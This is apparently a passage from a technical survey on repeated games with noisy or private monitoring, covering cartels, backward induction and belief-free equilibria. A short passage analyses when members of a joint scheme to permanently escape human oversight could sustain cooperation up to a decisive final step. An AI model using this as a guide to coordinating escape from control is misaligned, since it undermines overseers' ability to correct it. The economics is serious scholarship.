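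The firms could not sustain their agreement by judging each other on a whole month's prices to smooth out short-term noise, because each firm would watch the average as the month went on. After a run of high prices, a price war would be unlikely and a firm could safely produce more. After a run of low prices, the firms would have to cut output to avoid a war, but they would share the cost of doing so. Each firm would therefore have a reason to overproduce early in the month, since the other would bear part of the cost of the later cuts.

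Payments between the firms do not help either, because the price does not show who overproduced. Suppose one firm serves the whole market while the other produces nothing, and they swap roles from time to time. To deter the idle firm from producing secretly, they could agree that a low price extends the active firm's turn. The active firm would then want to overproduce to lower the price and extend its turn.

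The lysine cartel, a group of companies that produced an amino acid, ran into this difficulty when it first tried to hold a target price. Prices fell, and the European firms blamed the American company ADM. ADM was overproducing, but the others could not prove it from the price. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that these reports let the cartel identify overproducers and also replaced a continuous stream of prices with monthly totals.

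A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that reacting quickly loses its advantage when monitoring is imperfect. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had participants choose output repeatedly while seeing only noisy prices, and varied how long they had to wait before changing it. Being able to react quickly should make collusion easier when monitoring is perfect, but it did not make collusion easier in this experiment.

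### Patience relative to information

*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) examines how patient players must be when each round reveals little. It compares the discount rate, 1−δ, with the detectability of a defection, the measure from the first section of how far a defection shifts the probabilities of the signals. If detectability is much smaller than the discount rate, players in any equilibrium behave almost as they would in a single round. If it is much larger, nearly all payoffs better than the stage game's equilibrium are possible, provided that each player's action produces its own separate public signal and no signal is extremely rare.

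Suppose the worked game has a separate signal about each player, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 6 per cent. At a δ of 0.9, the bound from the first section limits each player to cooperating in at most about 8 per cent of rounds, with later rounds counting for less. At 0.99, the limit is 83 per cent. The bound applies to every Nash equilibrium, so better strategies cannot raise these limits.

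Shorter rounds harm cooperation only in some cases. As rounds shorten, the information in each round and the discount rate can fall in the same proportion. Their ratio then stays the same, and sufficiently patient players can still cooperate if they have a separate signal about each player. The two firms above fail to cooperate because the single price they observe does not show which of them defected.

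A larger group needs more information or more patience. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026), Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that every member sometimes has an accident, independently of the others. Without accidents, a single yes-or-no signal of whether anyone defected could be enough to discipline a group of any size. With accidents, the public signal's information about individual members has to grow in proportion to the group, unless the members also become more patient. A single market price carries no more information when a thousand firms watch it than when ten do, so the thousand firms have to be about a hundred times as patient, meaning that 1−δ has to be a hundredth as large.

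Random inspections come close to the best use of limited information. In each round the group checks some members at random, publishes the results, and punishes only those whose own results look bad. Punishing everyone for a poor overall result is far less effective, because one member's defection rarely decides whether the group passes the test. The patience required for collective punishment, measured by 1/(1−δ), grows exponentially with the size of the group.

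Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers as an example of targeted punishment. This cartel has more than 7,000 producers and accounts for over 90 per cent of Canadian output. The federation monitors each member's sales. It can have a suspect's premises searched and syrup impounded, and a persistent offender may eventually lose the farm. But the federation has the government's approval and can take offenders to court, neither of which is available to a group that has to stay hidden.

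### When no punishment can follow

Even perfect monitoring does not deter defection in the last round, because no later round remains in which to punish it. Suppose that both players know the worked game will end after round 100. Both will defect in that round. In round 99 they know that the next round will bring mutual defection whatever they do, so they defect then as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

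Uncertainty about when the game ends can restore cooperation, but only if there is no known last possible round. If the game might stop at any time but cannot go beyond round 100, players who reach round 100 will defect, so they will also defect in round 99, and so on back to the first round. If there is no such limit, otherwise patient players can cooperate as long as the chance of another round stays at one in three or higher, the same threshold as before. If they foresee that the chance will eventually fall below a third and stay there, they will defect from that point on, and therefore in earlier rounds too.

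Doubts about the other player's payoffs can also help sustain cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long game with a fixed end, players can come close to any payoffs above their minmax levels if there is a small chance that a player's payoffs differ from those everyone expects. A player with such payoffs might want to carry out a punishment, which can make it worthwhile for an ordinary player to act as if it wanted to as well.

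Other defections are final because they leave the victim unable to retaliate. Suppose that a defection in the worked game succeeds in this with probability s, and that the defector then collects X in every later round. If it fails, both players defect permanently. Cooperation requires

2 ≥ 3(1−δ) + δsX.

When s is zero, this is the original condition, which patience makes easier to satisfy. For very patient players, the condition is approximately sX ≤ 2. If the prize is 10 per round, cooperation is impossible once the chance of success reaches 20 per cent, however patient the players are. Patient players resist an ordinary defection because the gain is brief and the loss is long. But the gain from a successful takeover is permanent, so patient players give it as much weight as they give permanent cooperation.

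A joint scheme with a decisive last step therefore poses a different problem from an open-ended cartel, which earns its profits month by month and has no natural final month. A scheme to escape human oversight for good might bring its members little until the last step, and they might not need one another afterwards. If a member could take the others' share at the last step, or do better by betraying the plan, the others would expect it, and backward induction would threaten cooperation in all the earlier steps.

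But a last step can also help sustain cooperation. Suppose that, after 100 rounds of the worked game, each player receives 5 if both take part in a final step and 0 otherwise, with no way to gain by betraying the other. Both taking part and both staying out are then equilibria of the final step. The players can threaten to stay out if anyone defects earlier, and since a defection gains only 1, patient players will cooperate throughout. The effect of a last step depends on whether a member gains more by completing it or by betraying the others. If the members would still depend on one another afterwards, for instance to keep what they had won, the step would not really be the last round, and the threat of later punishment could still deter betrayal.

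Delay weakens even the favorable case. If defections take 50 rounds to detect, a player can defect in each of the last 50 rounds and still collect a payoff of 5 from an unsuspecting partner in the final round.

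## Private signals and the breakdown of agreed punishment

If each player receives its own independent signal of what the other did, two players cannot sustain cooperation simply by agreeing to punish bad signals forever. This is true even if the signals are almost always right, because a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to punish after a bad signal.

### Why players ignore bad signals

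Suppose that in the worked game each player misreads the other's action 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other's errors, and that both plan to play grim trigger, with δ = 0.9. B cooperates in the first round, but A receives a bad signal.

1. B's strategy is to cooperate in the first round, so the signal must be an error.
2. B's signal came from a separate draw, so there is a 95 per cent chance that B received a good signal and will cooperate in the next round.
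3. If A starts punishing, B will almost certainly notice and defect permanently in return. Punishing would earn A an average of about 0.30 per round from then on. Carrying on as if the signal had been good would earn about 1.05.

A therefore ignores the signal. B can predict this, so B can defect in the first round, gain 1 and expect no punishment. A can do the same, so the plan fails. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, point out that more precise monitoring does not help. If the error rate fell to 0.1 per cent, A would be even more certain that B had seen nothing wrong.

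The firms in Green and Porter's cartel also know that nobody cheated, but each still fights the price war because it expects the others to fight. With independent private signals, A has no reason to expect B to fight.

### How a bad signal changes beliefs

Let x be the probability that A assigned to a defection by B before seeing the signal. By Bayes' rule, a bad signal changes it to

0.95x / [0.95x + 0.05(1−x)].

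The last column of the table assumes that B either defected in both rounds or in neither.

| Suspicion beforehand | After one bad signal | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 1% | 16% | 78% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% |

Each bad signal multiplies the odds of defection by 19, the ratio of 95 to 5, so a single bad signal raises a suspicion of 5 per cent to 50 per cent. But if a player is certain that the other cooperated, the odds start at zero and bad signals leave them there. In an equilibrium without randomizing, every player has this certainty, because each is assumed to know the other's strategy.

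### What the anti-folk theorems rule out

In the first part of *On the theory of repeated games with private information*, Matsushima (1991) turned this reasoning into a general result, known as an anti-folk theorem. Jehiel and Samuelson set out the three assumptions it rests on.

- The players' signals are conditionally independent.
- The players use pure strategies, meaning that they never randomize.
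- A player's action depends only on its beliefs about what the others have done and seen. If two histories leave it with the same beliefs, it acts the same way after both.

Under these assumptions, the players in any equilibrium play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round. In the worked game, they always defect. A knows what B did in the first round because B does not randomize, and A learns nothing about B's signal from its own because the signals are independent. So A has the same beliefs after a good signal as after a bad one and acts the same way after both, which means B's first action does not affect A's later play. The same argument applies to each later round.

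The third assumption is less innocent than it looks. A player who strictly prefers one action will satisfy it automatically. A player who violates it must find punishing and cooperating equally good, since its beliefs are the same in both cases and it nevertheless acts differently. Such players can still sustain cooperation. Matsushima (2001), in *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals of almost any accuracy, using only pure strategies. The 1991 theorem therefore rules out pure strategies in which players have a strict reason to punish, but not pure strategies in general. (The next section describes strategies that rely on indifference.)

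*On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private* (Compte, 2002) studies trigger strategies in a prisoner's dilemma. A player using such a strategy never returns to cooperation after starting to defect. If the players are patient enough, any equilibrium in these strategies gives them payoffs close to their minmax payoffs, which are 0 in the worked game. Waiting for more bad signals before punishing does not help, but with public signals, patient players could do well by making permanent defection unlikely after any one bad signal. The result does not apply to players who forgive or to players who are not very patient.

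### Giving bad signals a meaning

Tadashi Sekiguchi obtained the first positive result in 1997, and *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Sekiguchi, 2000) explains how it works. Before the first round, each player secretly picks permanent defection with a small probability and the grim trigger otherwise. A bad signal in the first round may then mean that the other player chose to defect from the start.

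Suppose again that each player misreads 5 per cent of actions, but that δ is only 0.387. If each player picks permanent defection with a probability of about 7 per cent and the grim trigger otherwise, the other is indifferent between the two. From then on, a player prefers to defect whenever it thinks there is more than a 7 per cent chance that the other has switched to permanent defection. Given its beliefs, a player that chose the grim trigger has a reason to follow it.

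- After a good signal in the first round, A puts the chance that B will defect from now on at about 5 per cent, so A cooperates.
- After a bad signal in the first round, A puts it at about 60 per cent and starts punishing.
- If a bad signal arrives after many good ones, A can be fairly sure that B started with the grim trigger. But two explanations are about equally likely. A may have misread B's action just now, or B may have misread A's action one round earlier and already be punishing. A puts the chance of further defection by B at just over half, and punishes.
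- Once A has started punishing, B will almost certainly notice and defect too, so A has no reason to stop.

The low discount factor matters because impatient players lose little if they set off mutual defection by mistake. At a δ of 0.9, A would want to punish only if the chance that B had switched to permanent defection exceeded about 88 per cent, and all of these suspicions are well below that. Greater patience made cooperation easier under perfect monitoring, but here it makes players unwilling to carry out the punishment.

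For patient players, Sekiguchi divides the game into separate threads, as in the previous section. With nine threads, a δ of 0.9 becomes about 0.387 within each thread, and the players average about 1.75 each. This does not contradict Compte's result, because a player defecting in one thread may still cooperate in the next, so its overall behavior is not a trigger strategy in Compte's sense.

As the error rate falls towards zero, payoffs from this method can approach the full 2. The original result covered only this efficient outcome and required nearly perfect monitoring. Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, extended it to every prisoner's dilemma, to larger groups and, in some cases, to all feasible payoffs above the minmax level. They also showed that players can use the grim trigger without randomizing only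 if their signals are positively correlated, so that one player's error makes an error by the other more likely.

The method's main weakness is that players must randomize in exact proportions, but each is indifferent and so has no incentive to do so. The proportions are also sensitive to the players' patience. Raising δ from 0.387 to 0.40 would raise the required chance of permanent defection from 7 to 11 per cent.

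Real doubt about the other player can replace randomizing. Suppose two players with a δ of 0.387 both intend to play the grim trigger, but each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other will always defect. After one bad signal in the first round, a player puts the chance of further defection at about 20 per cent, which is high enough to make punishing worthwhile. But this does not carry over directly to patient players, because a permanent defector would defect in every thread, so the threads would no longer be separate games.

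Jehiel and Samuelson show that players may also cooperate because they misunderstand one another. In their model, players form expectations from a record of other players' games, which lists actions but not private signals. A player might compare how often players cooperated before anyone had defected with how often they cooperated afterward. In a small example, these frequencies are 5/8 and 1/4. A player who expects its partner to follow the same pattern will believe that defecting would make the partner much less cooperative. This belief is mistaken, since the partner cannot react to a defection it did not see, but it gives the player a reason to cooperate. Jehiel and Samuelson give conditions under which such cooperation lasts. Whether punishment breaks down therefore depends partly on how well players understand one another's strategies and information.

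### Signals that almost always agree

Independent signals are an extreme case. Under almost-public monitoring, a player who receives a bad signal can be nearly sure that the other player did too, so there is again a reason to punish. Whether cooperation survives then depends on how much of the past the players' strategies use.

Suppose the worked game has a public signal that is bad 5 per cent of the time if both players cooperate, 50 per cent if one defects and 80 per cent if both do. One simple strategy is to cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one, ignoring everything earlier. If both players start by cooperating and then follow this rule, it is an equilibrium for values of δ between about 0.61 and 0.74, and at a δ of 0.7 they average 1.85 each. (Above that range, players would rather cooperate during a punishment to end it sooner, but they can divide the game into threads.)

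Now suppose that each player reads the signal privately and very occasionally misreads it. If A reads a bad signal, B has almost certainly read one as well and will defect, so A should defect too. If their readings differ, their actions will differ for one round, then match again the next time their readings do.

The rule in this example has bounded recall, meaning that a player's action depends only on the last few signals. Mailath and Morris (2002) showed in *Repeated games with almost-public monitoring* that equilibria with this property survive when the signals become slightly private. Their later paper extended the result to players who receive different kinds of private signals. The result applies to strict equilibria, in which players are not indifferent between actions.

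The grim trigger also fails in this example. It has unlimited recall, since a single bad signal affects every later round. Suppose A reads a bad signal and starts defecting. A is almost sure that B read it too, but sees a 0.1 per cent chance that B missed it and is still cooperating. Each good signal A then reads raises that chance, because a good signal is two and a half times as likely when one player is still cooperating as when both are defecting. After eight good signals in a row, the chance is about 60 per cent. After a few more, A would do better to cooperate again, but under the grim trigger A must keep defecting. Mailath and Morris found that the grim trigger still works despite small misreadings if good signals are more likely when both players defect than when only one does. But this would be odd in a partnership, where a project should be more likely to succeed with one person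 working than with none.

More forgiving triggers can fail too. Suppose players start punishing only after a second bad signal, and A reads its first bad signal after a very long run of good ones. A is supposed to keep cooperating. But B has probably read the same bad signal, and has probably also misread one good signal as bad during that run. This would be B's second bad signal, so A should expect B to start punishing and should defect at once.

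Mailath and Morris generalized these examples to strategies under which some sequence of signals can keep players out of step indefinitely once they have disagreed. Suppose such strategies have a finite number of states and form a strict equilibrium when signals are public. They stop being an equilibrium when signals are private and contain enough extra detail about the other player's actions, however close the signals are to being public.

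The sequences that cause the trouble are often very unlikely. In the grim trigger example, eight good signals in a row during mutual defection occur with a probability of about 3 in a million, so a player who followed the strategy regardless would probably lose very little on average. The failure is therefore less serious for players who would accept an approximate equilibrium. Mailath and Morris considered changing the strategies only after these sequences, but each change seemed to require further changes.

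Limiting patient players to recent signals largely does not reduce what they can achieve, as Hörner and Olszewski (2006) showed in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* In their construction, long phases of ordinary play alternate with short phases in which the players use their actions to communicate the payoffs promised for the next long phase. They can then forget everything earlier. This gives a folk theorem that survives when the signals become slightly private, although with only two players it covers just the payoffs that are better for both than a stage-game equilibrium. The players also need a public lottery and at least as many signals as combinations of actions, which means four in the worked game. The memory they use is finite but grows without limit as they become more patient.

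### Agreeing on when punishment begins

All these failures have the same cause. To punish together, players must agree on when the punishment starts, and private signals, unlike public ones, do not make this common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989, two players would gain by taking a risky action together under certain conditions, but only one can observe whether those conditions hold. If they do, that player's computer emails the other's, which automatically sends a confirmation. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Rubinstein showed that if the informed player avoids the risk when the conditions do not hold, then in equilibrium both players also avoid it when they do, however many messages have arrived.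 A player waiting for a confirmation cannot tell whether its last message or the reply was lost.

When signals are almost public, a player who reads one is nearly certain that the others read the same one, so each round's signal is close to common knowledge. Over enough rounds, however, a misreading is almost bound to happen, so the whole history is not close to common knowledge. Strategies with bounded recall work because players need to agree only about the last few rounds.

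Players can also fix in advance the rounds in which a punishment may start. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) uses such a schedule to support payoffs better than a stage-game equilibrium. Play is divided into cycles of fixed length, and the last round of each cycle serves as an announcement. If anyone deviates, the others play the stage-game equilibrium until the end of the cycle, including in the announcement round. Their actions in that round alone determine whether the next cycle is cooperative, so nobody needs to remember who first broke the agreement or when. The paper also gives a folk theorem for monitoring that is both almost public and almost perfect, which replaces a flawed proof in Mailath and Morris (2002).

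Players don't need common knowledge if a signal can prove that someone defected. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) studies two firms that each observe only their own price, which varies within a limited range around a level set by their total output. If one firm produces more than agreed, the other may see a price that would have been impossible if both had kept to the agreement. Only the firm that sees this price knows it has proof, but it can start the punishment by raising its own output in the next round, which alerts the other. If prices vary little enough, the firms can earn the full cartel profit at the same discount factors as under perfect monitoring. This requires a false alarm rate of exactly zero, because if honest firms could see such a price even very rarely, a firm that trusted its partner would again put the signal down to chance.

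## Strategies that survive private signals

With private signals, a player who trusts its partner loses by punishing a bad signal, so it doesn't punish. Around 2000, economists found strategies that solve this problem by making the payoffs from punishing and cooperating exactly equal. Later work built on this idea to prove folk theorems for almost all two-player games with private signals. The remaining dispute is largely about whether players would punish when they gain nothing by it.

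### Keeping a partner indifferent

Piccione (2002), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, and Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, introduced these strategies. In the worked game, suppose each player misreads the other's action with probability ε. A and B each start in a reward state. In this state a player cooperates, and after a bad signal it moves to a punishment state with probability β. In the punishment state it defects, and after a good signal it returns to the reward state with probability β. Otherwise it stays in its current state.

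Let V_R be A's average payoff from now on when B is in the reward state, and V_P the same when B is in the punishment state. While B is in the reward state, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, but defecting makes a bad signal more likely. A is indifferent if both actions are worth V_R:

V_R = 2(1−δ) + δ[V_R − εβ(V_R − V_P)]

V_R = 3(1−δ) + δ[V_R − (1−ε)β(V_R − V_P)]

Subtracting one equation from the other gives δβ(V_R − V_P) = (1−δ)/(1−2ε). Putting this back into the first equation gives

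V_R = 2 − ε/(1−2ε).

When B is in the punishment state, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and the same steps give V_P = ε/(1−2ε). The probability β then has to be

β = (1−δ) / [δ(2−6ε)].

With an error rate of 5 per cent, V_R is 1.94 and V_P is 0.06. When δ is 0.9, β is 6.5 per cent, so the players ignore more than nine in ten bad signals.

| Error rate ε | Payoff V_R | Minimum δ | Bad signals punished at δ = 0.9 |
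|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99 | 0.34 | 5.7% |
| 5% | 1.94 | 0.37 | 6.5% |
| 10% | 1.88 | 0.42 | 7.9% |
| 20% | 1.67 | 0.56 | 14% |
| 30% | 1.25 | 0.83 | 56% |
| 33.3% or more | – | none | – |

*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) describes such punishments as fines. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a bad signal in effect fines A 1.11 in terms of one round's payoff. Defecting raises the chance of the fine by 90 percentage points, which cancels the gain of 1. A player who cooperates is still fined in 5 per cent of rounds, and so loses 0.06 per round on average. Symmetric punishment based on one public signal, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 95 per cent, causes exactly the same loss, so keeping the signals private adds no loss here.

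In the earlier example, player A trusts B and has just received a bad signal. A still knows that the signal is an error and that B will probably go on cooperating. But A now expects a payoff of 1.94 whether or not it punishes, so it is willing to punish with the required probability.

### What players no longer need to know

These strategies form a belief-free equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply whatever private history the other player has seen. As *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) points out, the players therefore never have to work out what the other probably saw. The correlation between their signals doesn't matter, because A's incentives depend only on what B sees and how B responds. A would gain nothing by secretly reading B's records. Ely and colleagues show that with pure actions in each state, A would not gain even by learning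 the outcome of B's initial random draw in advance.

The players do not need to use the same rule. With the rule above and a δ of 0.9, they cooperate for about 150 rounds on average before either defects. But the rule treats the two states alike, so mutual defection also lasts about 150 rounds once it starts, and over thousands of rounds it would be as common as mutual cooperation. This barely affects V_R, because rounds that far ahead count for little at this δ.

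A more forgiving rule avoids the problem without lowering V_R. Suppose a player punishes 13 per cent of bad signals and, once punishing, returns to cooperation with probability 24 per cent after a good signal and 11 per cent after a bad one. If both players do this, V_R is still 1.94, and in the long run both cooperate in about 92 per cent of rounds. If A uses one rule and B the other, each is still playing a best reply. Two agents that chose this kind of strategy separately could therefore be in equilibrium without agreeing on the details.

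Ely and Välimäki proved that, in the prisoner's dilemma, players who are patient enough and have accurate enough signals can get close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax level. To reach unequal payoffs, the players can follow a timetable or a public lottery that sets which actions each may take in a given round.

The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favorable. B can limit A's payoff to at most 0 by defecting, or guarantee A at least 2 by cooperating, without knowing what A will do. Most games do not allow this. Ely and colleagues give an example of a two-player game in which taking turns would bring each player 0.5 on average, but in every belief-free equilibrium each gets only 0.2, however patient the players are and however accurate their signals.

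Even in the worked game, more patience does not raise the payoff above 1.94 if the error rate stays at 5 per cent. To do better, the players have to use their signals differently.

### Judging a long block of rounds

A review strategy divides the game into long blocks. A player repeats one action throughout a block and counts the bad signals it receives. It decides whether to switch between rewarding and punishing only at the end of the block. Roy Radner used such strategies in the 1980s. Matsushima's folk theorem for independent signals, published in its final form in 2004, combines them with the two-state strategies above.

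Suppose each player in the worked game misreads 30 per cent of actions, so that judging each round separately gives a payoff of only 1.25. The players now review blocks of 100 rounds, and a partner fails a review by producing more than 36 bad signals. A partner who cooperates throughout produces 30 on average and fails 8 per cent of the time, while one who defects throughout averages 70 and almost always fails. As before, the players punish a failure with the probability that makes a partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting for the whole block. Very patient players then average 1.91, and with blocks of 1,000 rounds they can average 1.98.

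The threshold also has to deter occasional defection. If the players allowed 50 bad signals, a single defection would almost never change the result. With a threshold of 36, a single defection raises the chance of failing by 1.3 percentage points, which is enough to outweigh its gain of one-hundredth of the gain from defecting throughout.

Reviews work only if the agents are far more patient than the simple two-state rule requires. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, payoffs in the next block of 100 rounds have a weight of only about 0.003 per cent, so no threat to punish an agent in that block could matter. The weight rises to about 90 per cent when δ is 0.999.

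Reviews also depend on players not knowing how they are doing. If A knew halfway through a block that it had already failed, it would defect for the rest, and if it knew that it had plenty of room left, it would defect a few times. Independent signals prevent this because A's own signals reveal nothing about B's count. Two firms watching the same price have no such protection, as the previous sections explained. Private signals can therefore be an advantage. Symmetric punishment based on one public signal with the same error rates would give at most 1.25 at any level of patience. (The comparison is not quite even, since each private signal concerns one particular player and the public signal does not.)

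In many markets, though, private signals are correlated. If two firms both sell less in a recession, a firm with poor sales can infer that its rival's sales were probably poor too, and that the rival's review is therefore going against it. It may then stop cooperating. Matsushima (2002), in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts*, solves this problem by having each firm count only events that become more likely when its rival cheats but not when there is a recession. Such events almost always exist if the number of signals each firm can receive is large relative to the numbers of market conditions and rival actions. Two firms can then come close to the full cartel profit without communicating, even though each could make the secret price cuts that worried Stigler.

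Yamamoto (2012), in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, extends review strategies to larger groups and shows that they still work if the signals are very slightly correlated. With more than two players, those not under suspicion usually have to reward or punish the suspect together. In Yamamoto's construction, they coordinate by using their actions in some blocks to send messages. Because the signals are noisy, players may read the same message differently, so they need further blocks to agree on what it was.

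*Test-then-Punish*, a machine learning paper, also uses statistical reviews. Its players see one another's actions but not the probabilities with which they chose them, so they can detect cheating only by testing over many rounds. If they test continuously, they can control the chance of ever punishing an honest partner, but the method covers only cheats who deviate in the same way throughout. If they test in batches of fixed size, the method covers every kind of deviation and gives a subgame perfect equilibrium, but they can no longer keep the overall chance of a false punishment low over a long game.

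### How far the folk theorems now reach

Hörner and Olszewski proved the first general result in 2006. It covers any finite game with any number of players, provided each player's signal reveals the others' actions with probability close to 1. The set of feasible payoffs must also have as many dimensions as there are players, as under perfect monitoring. The signals can be independent, and the players don't need to communicate or use a public lottery.

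Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem for two players that does not require accurate signals. The theorem holds "generically", meaning that it can fail only in exceptional cases that a tiny change in the game or the signals would remove. It does not require communication or a public lottery, but each player must have enough different possible signals, so it may not cover players who learn only "good" or "bad". In a 2011 working paper with the same title, Sugaya gives a version for any number of players. That version covers a somewhat narrower range of payoffs because it uses only pure strategies to calculate each player's minmax payoff.

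| Result | Games | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Ely and Välimäki | Two-player prisoner's dilemma | Nearly accurate |
| Matsushima (2004) | Two-player prisoner's dilemma | Independent, of almost any accuracy |
| Hörner and Olszewski (2006) | Finite games with any number of players | Nearly accurate |
| Yamamoto | Prisoner's dilemma with any number of players | Independent or nearly so, of almost any accuracy |
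| Sugaya | Almost all two-player games | Almost any, if there are enough different signals |

The players may not need to know the error rates at the start. Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), in *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, proved a folk theorem for players who have to learn a fact about their situation from noisy private signals. For almost all signal distributions, the players eventually learn the fact and come close to common knowledge of it.

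When players are patient, private monitoring almost always allows as wide a range of equilibrium payoffs as perfect monitoring does. In 2000 it was still reasonable to think that private signals allowed cooperation only in special cases. But all these theorems hold signal quality fixed, or let it improve, and then let δ approach 1, so they do not show what players can achieve at a given level of patience.

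### Limits at a given level of patience

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring*, give an upper limit on payoffs in two-player games at a fixed discount factor. Under a simple condition, players with private signals can do no better than players with perfect monitoring and a mediator, a trusted go-between who privately advises each player. This limit is useful because private signals can sometimes help players, as the reviews show, so payoffs can exceed the best available under perfect monitoring alone. In the worked game, however, it rules out little, since perfect monitoring already allows payoffs of 2 each at a δ of 1/3.

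Suppose each player misreads 49 per cent of actions, independently of the other. Matsushima's folk theorem still applies, so sufficiently patient players can average close to 2. But under the first section's bound, which is based on how detectable a defection is, each player can cooperate in at most about 6 per cent of rounds at a δ of 0.9, and at most 63 per cent at 0.99. A group with such signals would gain very little from the theorem unless its members were extremely patient.

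Large groups face a similar limit. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) covers games where signals hardly change when any one player changes its action, which is typical when many players affect a single noisy total. If the players' patience is fixed, they behave in every round almost as they would in a single-round game. With private signals, the single-round behavior they approximate is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player may follow its own private recommendation.

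### Players with no reason to punish

Belief-free equilibria share the main weakness of Sekiguchi's method, which is that players gain nothing by following the prescribed probabilities. A player punishes 6.5 per cent of bad signals only because that rate keeps its partner willing to cooperate, and it would earn just as much by punishing none of them or all of them.

The equilibrium is also sensitive to mistakes about the other agent's patience. Suppose B punishes 6.5 per cent of bad signals because it believes A's δ is 0.9.

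| A's actual δ | A always cooperates | A always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.95 | 2.08 |
| 0.90 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 0.92 | 1.94 | 1.78 |

A will always defect if it is slightly less patient than B thinks, and will always cooperate and never punish if it is slightly more patient, so a B who realized this could defect safely. Such strategies therefore fail the test in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, which requires a strategy to work across a range of discount factors. With independent private signals, the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma that passes is defection in every round. The test is severe, though, since real partners might have a fair idea of each other's patience and could adjust the probability over time.

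Game theorists often justify random choices with John Harsanyi's purification argument. Each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons that only it knows, such as a passing inconvenience, so it always has a definite reason for its choice, but the choice looks random to others. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested whether this argument works for the strategies that Ely and Välimäki used, in the simple case of perfect monitoring. It fails if strategies can depend only on the last round. The original strategies rely on indifferent players treating two histories differently even when they expect the same future after both, and a player with small private reasons for its choices will not do that. The argument works if players can remember the whole game.

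Peski (2012) proved a related anti-folk theorem, which Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, summarizes. It has four assumptions.

- The players' strategies depend on only a finite part of the past.
- Small private shocks alter each player's preferences in every round.
- There are infinitely many possible signals.
- The signals are sufficiently connected with one another.

Every equilibrium then consists of playing a single-round equilibrium in each round, so in the worked game the players always defect. Limited memory, which helped players stay coordinated in the previous section, can therefore destroy cooperation when signals are rich and preferences fluctuate. This is consistent with Sugaya's theorem, whose model has no such shocks, and with the finding that bounded recall works when signals are almost public.

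### Invasion by defectors

Heller's own objection concerns a large population whose members meet in pairs and where more successful strategies spread. Suppose everyone uses the two-state rule for the worked game, with a 5 per cent error rate and δ = 0.9, and a few members start to defect in every round.

| | Against a two-state player | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state player gets | 1.94 | −0.65 |
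| Permanent defector gets | 1.94 | 0 |

The defectors earn exactly as much against the majority as everyone else does, because the two-state rule keeps every partner indifferent. They earn more against one another than the majority earns against them, since a two-state player takes some time to stop cooperating. The defectors therefore earn slightly more on average and spread. Once everyone defects, a small group of two-state players cannot reverse the process.

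Heller proved that this weakness is general. A belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, meaning that it resists every small invasion by a different strategy, only if the players repeat single-round equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma and many public-goods games, all other belief-free equilibria fail even a much weaker test, because a series of small invasions can lead the population away from them to a stable strategy. The argument extends to review strategies. Bhaskar and Obara's belief-based strategies, in which a player punishes because it suspects its partner, also fail the weaker test. According to Heller, no mechanism known in 2017 could make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma with independent, imperfect private signals and no communication, and it was still an open question whether one exists.

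Some experimental evidence also counts against these strategies as a description of how people behave. The two-state rule requires players to punish a smaller share of bad signals when the signals are more accurate, as the last column of the first table shows. In an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama (2013), which Heller cites, people instead retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate.

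### What defenders can answer

Sugaya and Takahashi (2013) showed that, except in special cases, belief-free equilibria are the only equilibria that survive small changes in how the players observe one another. Heller concludes that defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is robust both to such changes and to small invading groups of players who behave differently. A defender of belief-free equilibria could reply that few real agreements have to survive every small change of both kinds. The invasion argument depends on defectors meeting other defectors. It is weaker for two fixed partners who chose their strategies in advance, since neither would gain by switching to permanent defection.

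If the signals are correlated, cooperation can also rest on strict incentives, meaning that each player strictly prefers to follow its strategy. The bounded-recall strategies that work under almost-public monitoring can be evolutionarily stable. Kandori (2011) proposed the weakly belief-free equilibrium, in which players need to form beliefs only about what the other saw in the last round. If the signals are correlated enough, this equilibrium can support substantial cooperation with strict incentives.

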